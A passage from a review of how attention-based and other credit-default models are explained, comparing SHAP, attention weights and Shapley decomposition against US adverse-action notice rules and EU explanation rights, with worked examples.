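| Stevenson and colleagues | 60,000 small-business loans, about 9,550 defaults | AUC 0.86; 0.86 without text (new customers) | Influence of the text | Intervention: models with and without text |
| Qiu et al. | LendingClub loans | AUC 0.852; CatBoost 0.764 | Gates and attention | Not shown |
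| Korangi and colleagues | US mid-cap firms, 1990–2020 | AUC 0.821; XGBoost 0.727 | Shapley values of data sources | Intervention on whole data sources |
| Chohan and colleagues | 1,120 US firms, 312 distressed | C-index 0.821; 0.782 without attention | Attention to years | Shown for eight firms |
| Wu and colleagues | 4,172 farm loans, 64 defaults | AUC 0.747; 0.609 with ordinary features only | SHAP values of climate risks | Compared with retraining on one risk at a time |

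The interventions in the table all concern whole sources of data. None changes an attention weight, or an input with a high weight, to see whether an individual borrower's estimate responds. The results could help a bank decide whether a source of data, such as loan officers' notes, is worth buying or collecting, but they don't show why a particular applicant was refused.

### Why builders of attention models still use SHAP

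The design by Wu and colleagues suggests a practical reason to use SHAP rather than attention weights. Their climate transformer attends to months, and each month's vector combines all four risks. BERT attends to pieces of words, and the ordinary features bypass attention. The weights could at most single out a month or a word, so they could not compare waterlogging with the borrower's income. SHAP can put all of these on one scale. It also works for the two kinds of recurrent network that Wu and colleagues compare with the transformer.

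Korangi and colleagues give a similar reason. They consider attention weights helpful but wanted to know the relative importance of accounting, market and share price data, which the weights do not show. In both studies, the attention weights apply to units other than the ones the researchers wanted to know about.

Models that combine different architectures also need an explanation method that works for every part. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) combines a deep network with boosted trees on data from Experian, a credit bureau. Trees have no attention weights, but SHAP works for both parts, and the study averages the SHAP values calculated for each. The averages are exactly the combined model's SHAP values if that model averages the two predictions and both calculations treat missing features the same way, because Shapley values add up across models.

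SHAP does not guarantee a useful explanation, however. *Leveraging Convolutional Neural Network-Transformer Synergy for Predictive Modeling in Risk-Based Applications* (2024) combines a transformer with a convolutional network, which picks out local patterns, to predict credit default. The loan's term and "subGrade" are prominent in its SHAP chart. If "subGrade" is the lender's own risk grade, as the name suggests, the chart does not show the reasons behind that grade. The same problem arises with the loan data that Pratama and Tseng studied.

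SHAP is also less informative about text once a network has turned it into numbers. *Bond Default Prediction with Text Embeddings, Undersampling and Deep Learning* (2021) uses SHAP on a model of US municipal bonds and finds that descriptions of the funded projects, combined with the state and the purpose of the borrowing, had the most influence. An investor learns that the description mattered, but not which words in it. EMDLOT's chapter weights have the same limitation.

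### What lenders and platforms disclose

Lenders' accounts of these models focus on prediction. Braithwaite and colleagues list experiments on nuFormer's size, the length of the transaction history, the amount of training data, other prediction tasks, other regions and the removal of components. None of these experiments tests an explanation of a customer's score, although the model is already in use.

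Davoodabadi and Shakeri (2026), in *TRUST-SCF*, describe a transformer from Barook, a company whose platform finances purchases between businesses. They tested it on more than 300,000 transactions. It predicts how many days late the next repayment will be, not whether the customer will default. Part of its attention follows a formula that people can read. Before the softmax, the network adjusts the score of each past transaction by this amount:

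$$\text{adjustment} = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)^2 - \lambda k$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the shares of available credit that the past and new transactions use, and $k$ is how many places back the past transaction lies in the customer's history. The network learns $\sigma$ and $\lambda$. The formula favours past transactions that were recent and used a similar share of credit.

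Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the new transaction uses 90% of the customer's credit. A transaction five places back that also used 90% gets −0.5. The previous transaction, which used 30%, gets −4.6. If the rest of their scores are equal, the older transaction receives about 60 times as much weight.

This is more informative than an ordinary heat map, because anyone who knows $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ can work out why the formula gives one transaction more weight than another. But the learned part of the score can still override the formula, and the weight does not show whether a transaction raised or lowered the predicted delay. Davoodabadi and Shakeri also calculate a customer's score by running the model at different levels of credit use. The resulting curve shows directly how the predicted delay changes with transaction size, so it may be a better explanation than the attention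 weights.

*Neural Learning of Online Consumer Credit Risk* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2019) uses a recurrent network to divide the risk of each customer of a Chinese e-commerce lender into willingness to repay, ability to repay and shopping behaviour. The network uses records of browsing, orders and loans. Two of the three researchers worked at the finance company JD Digits. Their sample has 38,182 loans and 11,184 defaults, a high rate because they chose half of the 5,000 customers from those who had defaulted.

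This explanation uses terms that a credit officer already understands, and it avoids having to interpret attention weights. But nobody can observe willingness or ability directly, so Wang and colleagues infer them from how customers repaid and train the network to match them. A customer who lost a job and one who chose not to pay may have similar repayment records. To check the labels, the lender could use employment records that the network never saw to test whether the ability score falls for customers who lost their income.

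## What the law requires lenders to explain

A lender that refuses a loan has to explain that particular decision. US and EU law set different requirements for the explanation, but neither prescribes a technical method. Few of the published studies try to explain individual decisions.

### What a US refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Congress passed it in 1974 and added the duty to explain refusals in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that states either the specific principal reasons for the refusal or the applicant's right to obtain them.

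The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the notice may list only factors that the system scored, and it must include every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

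These rules require lenders to give accurate reasons but little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". Regulation B includes sample forms with checklists of reasons, but under its Appendix C, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking the closest reason on the list does not satisfy the rule. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

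The CFPB also does not accept "we used your credit report" as a reason. If the lender refused credit because the report showed unpaid debts, the notice must give those debts as the reason. By the same logic, a notice that gives only the lender's own loan grade, or a transformer's summary score for a transaction history, may not be specific enough.

The CFPB gives two example methods for selecting the reasons. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Lenders may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example. Both examples assume that each factor has its own score, as in a scorecard. A network whose features interact has no such scores, so the lender must first find a way to calculate them.

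### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a law firm's alert, summarises a May 2022 CFPB circular warning that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI may not rely on the sample checklist if its reasons are inaccurate or not specific.

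The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day as part of a wider review, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Lenders lost the CFPB's explanation of how the rule applies to algorithms, but the rule itself stayed in force.

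In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule changes three things:

- ECOA claims can no longer rest on disparate impact, which means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group.
- The ban on discouraging applicants is narrower.
- Special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups face new conditions.

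None of these changes concerns refusal notices. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, which summarises the amendments, still lists notification of adverse action as a subject the regulation covers. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). CustomsMobile's copy of Appendix C, last checked for updates a month later, still includes the warning about ticking the closest reason.

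*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the amendments on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such suit. The suit concerns the same three changes, not the notices.

The amendments may even make accurate notices more important. Shanklin and colleagues explain that Congress wanted to deter discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions, and that this mainly works against direct discrimination. If the CFPB no longer recognises disparate impact, its enforcement depends on detecting direct discrimination. Such discrimination would be harder to detect if an explanation method attributed a decision to a harmless factor when the model had used a protected one.

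### What applicants in the EU can ask for

Several overlapping EU laws apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit bureau's production of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Credit bureaus therefore cannot avoid these duties by leaving the final refusal to the lender.

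In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

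Under this ruling, a faithful explanation can still be legally inadequate. The full equation of an additive network is exact, but the equation alone would not be the explanation the Court described. A complete table of attention weights would be worse, because it is just as hard to read and does not determine the result.

For consumer loans, the most specific rule is in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, identifies its Article 18(8) as the central provision. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. This goes further than the US rule, under which a lender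 can name a factor without saying how it affected the decision.

The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But this right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring. That conclusion may be too broad, since the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover home mortgages. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties on high-risk systems such as credit scoring were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest.

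### Dividing the gap between refusal and approval

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons for a US notice in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method starts with a refused applicant $x^D$ and a reference profile $x^A$ that the model would approve. It divides the difference between their log-odds of default, $f$, among the features:

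$$f(x^D) - f(x^A) = \sum_k E_k$$

The features with the largest $E_k$ become the reasons. In an additive model, $E_k$ is the feature's term for the applicant minus its term for the reference. If features interact, the method uses Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over the possible orders of switching from one profile to the other. With two features, this gives

$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\big]$$

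Feature 1 changes in both brackets, while feature 2 stays at the applicant's value in the first and at the reference value in the second.

Suppose the log-odds are 2 × utilisation + delinquency + utilisation × delinquency, plus a constant. The applicant has a utilisation of 0.9 and a delinquency of 1, and the reference has 0.6 and 0. The gap in log-odds is 3.7 − 1.2 = 2.5. Utilisation receives 0.6 from its own term and 0.15 from the interaction, and delinquency receives 1 and 0.75. Their totals, 0.75 and 1.75, add up to 2.5.

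Unlike most versions of SHAP, this procedure compares the applicant with a single profile, so the lender does not have to draw missing values from other borrowers. The lender only has to run the model on mixtures of the two profiles, which works for any network. The number of mixtures doubles with each added feature and exceeds 16 million for 24 features. If the model contains only pairwise interactions, the researchers' formula needs four evaluations for each of the 276 pairs, or 1,104 in all. Grouping related features also reduces the number of evaluations.

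Mixing two profiles can create impossible applicants unless balance, limit and utilisation change together. If the lender groups these three features as "card use", it must still give a specific reason in the notice.

### The choice of reference

The Wells Fargo researchers say their method works with any reference and discuss several. A common practice is to use very favourable values for every feature, although they think percentiles such as the median are more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which shows the smallest change sufficient for approval. That point depends on an estimated boundary and differs between applicants, so it may be hard to explain to customers. A lender can also restrict the search to features that applicants can realistically change.

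As with the first scorecard, the choice can reverse the order of the reasons. Suppose the log-odds are 2 × utilisation + delinquency, and the same applicant has a utilisation of 0.9 and a delinquency value of 1.

| Reference | Utilisation | Delinquency | Contribution of utilisation | Contribution of delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Profile that just passes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

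Utilisation is the main reason in the top row and delinquency in the bottom row. Both comparisons follow examples in the official interpretation and describe the model exactly. A notice with room for both reasons would avoid the problem here, but in a model with 24 features the choice of reference could determine which factors the notice lists.

Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in simulated credit bureau data. They compared each refused applicant with 50 reference applicants who had narrowly passed. One version chose the 50 at random from those who had narrowly passed, and the other chose those whom the model's decision trees treated as most similar to the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the two versions for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula, while keeping the same reference applicants, changed the leading reason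 for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of reference applicants mattered much more than the model's errors.

The most detailed example is an applicant with one account at least 90 days late, 53% of a $30,809 card limit in use, and an oldest account more than 24 years old.

| | Random narrow passers | Similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Their average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
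| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of card use | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The similar applicants had all paid late too, so late payments explain less of the gap between them and the applicant, and card use becomes the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

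The file-age row shows how an accurate notice can mislead. When the applicant is compared with the random group, file age is the second-largest reason, even though the applicant has a very long credit history. The researchers had built in a rule that younger files carry less risk at high utilisation. A notice listing "length of credit history" would name the factor correctly and would not have to state whether the history was too long or too short. The applicant would almost certainly conclude that it was too short.

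Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice should explain why the lender refused instead of approving and show applicants where they fell short. This is a good reason not to compare everyone with an ideal borrower, but it does not settle the case above, where both groups had narrowly passed. A lender also has to decide whether the reference should resemble the applicant, and should do so before seeing which reasons that choice produces.

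Ordinary SHAP software can set the comparison group without the lender noticing. It usually compares an applicant with a sample of the training data. Since lenders mostly know the outcomes only of loans they made, the comparison is then with an average over accepted borrowers, which matches neither of the CFPB's examples.

### Interactions and short lists

Even when the reference point for comparison is settled, Shapley values can omit an important factor from a notice that lists only a few reasons. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency independently adds 3, and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice listing the top two reasons would mention neither credit history nor utilisation.

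| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gave two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had recorded utilisation wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

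Ranking factors by their separate effects overlooks factors that can stand in for each other, such as utilisation and balance. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules do not settle which of the two rankings to use, because they require the actual principal reasons but do not specify how to divide a joint effect. In their example, a notice with four reasons would include all the factors. A lender could also search for the smallest sets of realistic changes that would lead to approval, and check that the notice covers at least one of them.

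### Why attention weights are not enough

The US rule requires lenders to state the factors that counted against the applicant, and attention weights do not identify them. The weights have no sign, so they do not show whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant, and they involve no comparison with an approved applicant. In the following example, a one-layer attention network with a linear output takes two features as input, and an approved applicant has the same weights as a rejected applicant with the same income.

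| | Weight | Value | Refused applicant's contribution | Approved applicant's contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 3.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

A notice based on the larger weight would name income, even though income lowered the estimated risk and was the same for the approved applicant. The difference between the two applicants' estimated risks comes entirely from utilisation.

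Multiplying each weight by its value and subtracting the approved applicant's result gives the right answer here, but only because both applicants have the same weights. If the network gave the approved applicant weights of 0.8 and 0.2, that applicant's contributions would be −0.8 and +0.1. Income would seem to add 0.2 to the gap, even though both applicants earn the same. This apparent effect comes from the shift in attention, which the difference in utilisation must have caused.

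The Wells Fargo procedure avoids this error because it changes the inputs and lets the network recompute its weights. Switching income to the approved applicant's value changes nothing when the two incomes are equal, so income receives exactly zero. To produce lawful reasons from an attention network, a lender would therefore need to:

- choose an approved reference profile and a policy for selecting it,
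- replace the applicant's features, in sensible groups, with the reference values and run the whole network again,
- express the results as factors an applicant can recognise, such as late payments instead of "month 4",
- check that realistic changes to the named factors would lower the estimated risk.

These steps don't use the attention weights, although the weights might help a lender choose which months or transactions to test first. A lender could instead try to show that ranking features by attention gives results "substantially similar" to one of the CFPB's examples. But to show this, it would have to calculate the comparison-based reasons for many refused applicants, and it could put those reasons directly in the notices.

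Explanations from row attention fail the US rule for a different reason. "Similar borrowers defaulted" does not name a factor in the applicant's record.

### Justification instead of explanation

Górski argues that even good technical explanations are the wrong goal. Many of them obscure the reasons for a decision with complexity and give consumers nothing to act on, so lenders comply with transparency rules only formally. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Explainable AI describes how a decision was reached, while "justifiable AI" would provide a defence of it based on legal, procedural and social norms. Górski reads the EU right to an explanation as including such a defence.

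In one of Górski's illustrations, being 55 years old contributed 40% towards a refusal. That may be a faithful explanation, but the applicant also needs to know whether the lender was allowed to use age in this way. The Consumer Credit Directive requires assessments to use relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about a consumer's finances. Neither SHAP nor attention can show that a feature meets this standard.

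However, a legally sound justification can still misstate why an applicant was refused. If a model refused someone because of age, the lender could point to the applicant's debts, which might also have been grounds for refusal. US notices exist partly to prevent this. The proposal is convincing on Górski's broad reading, which adds justification to technical explanation. The lender should first establish which factors the model used and then defend using them.

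### How people judge explanations of loan decisions

Experiments with hypothetical applicants show what people want from these explanations, but not whether the explanations are true. Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked participants how fair they found several automated decisions, including one about a loan application. The style of explanation affected their judgments mainly when they saw several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the situations outweighed any effect of the explanation. A refused applicant normally sees only one notice, so a bank that asks a panel to compare designs may overestimate how much the design matters.

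Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, gave participants different amounts of information about an automated loan decision. The amount affected how well informed participants felt, and those who felt better informed tended to trust the system more. In their comments, participants asked for explanations that were consistent, showed whether a higher value of a factor helped or hurt, and suggested an action they could take. US law does not require a notice to state the direction of a factor's effect or suggest an action, and attention weights provide neither.

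Participants can also feel informed by a refusal notice without understanding the decision. A stricter experiment would show them a notice, ask which change to the application would lead to approval, and check their answers by running the model on the changed application.
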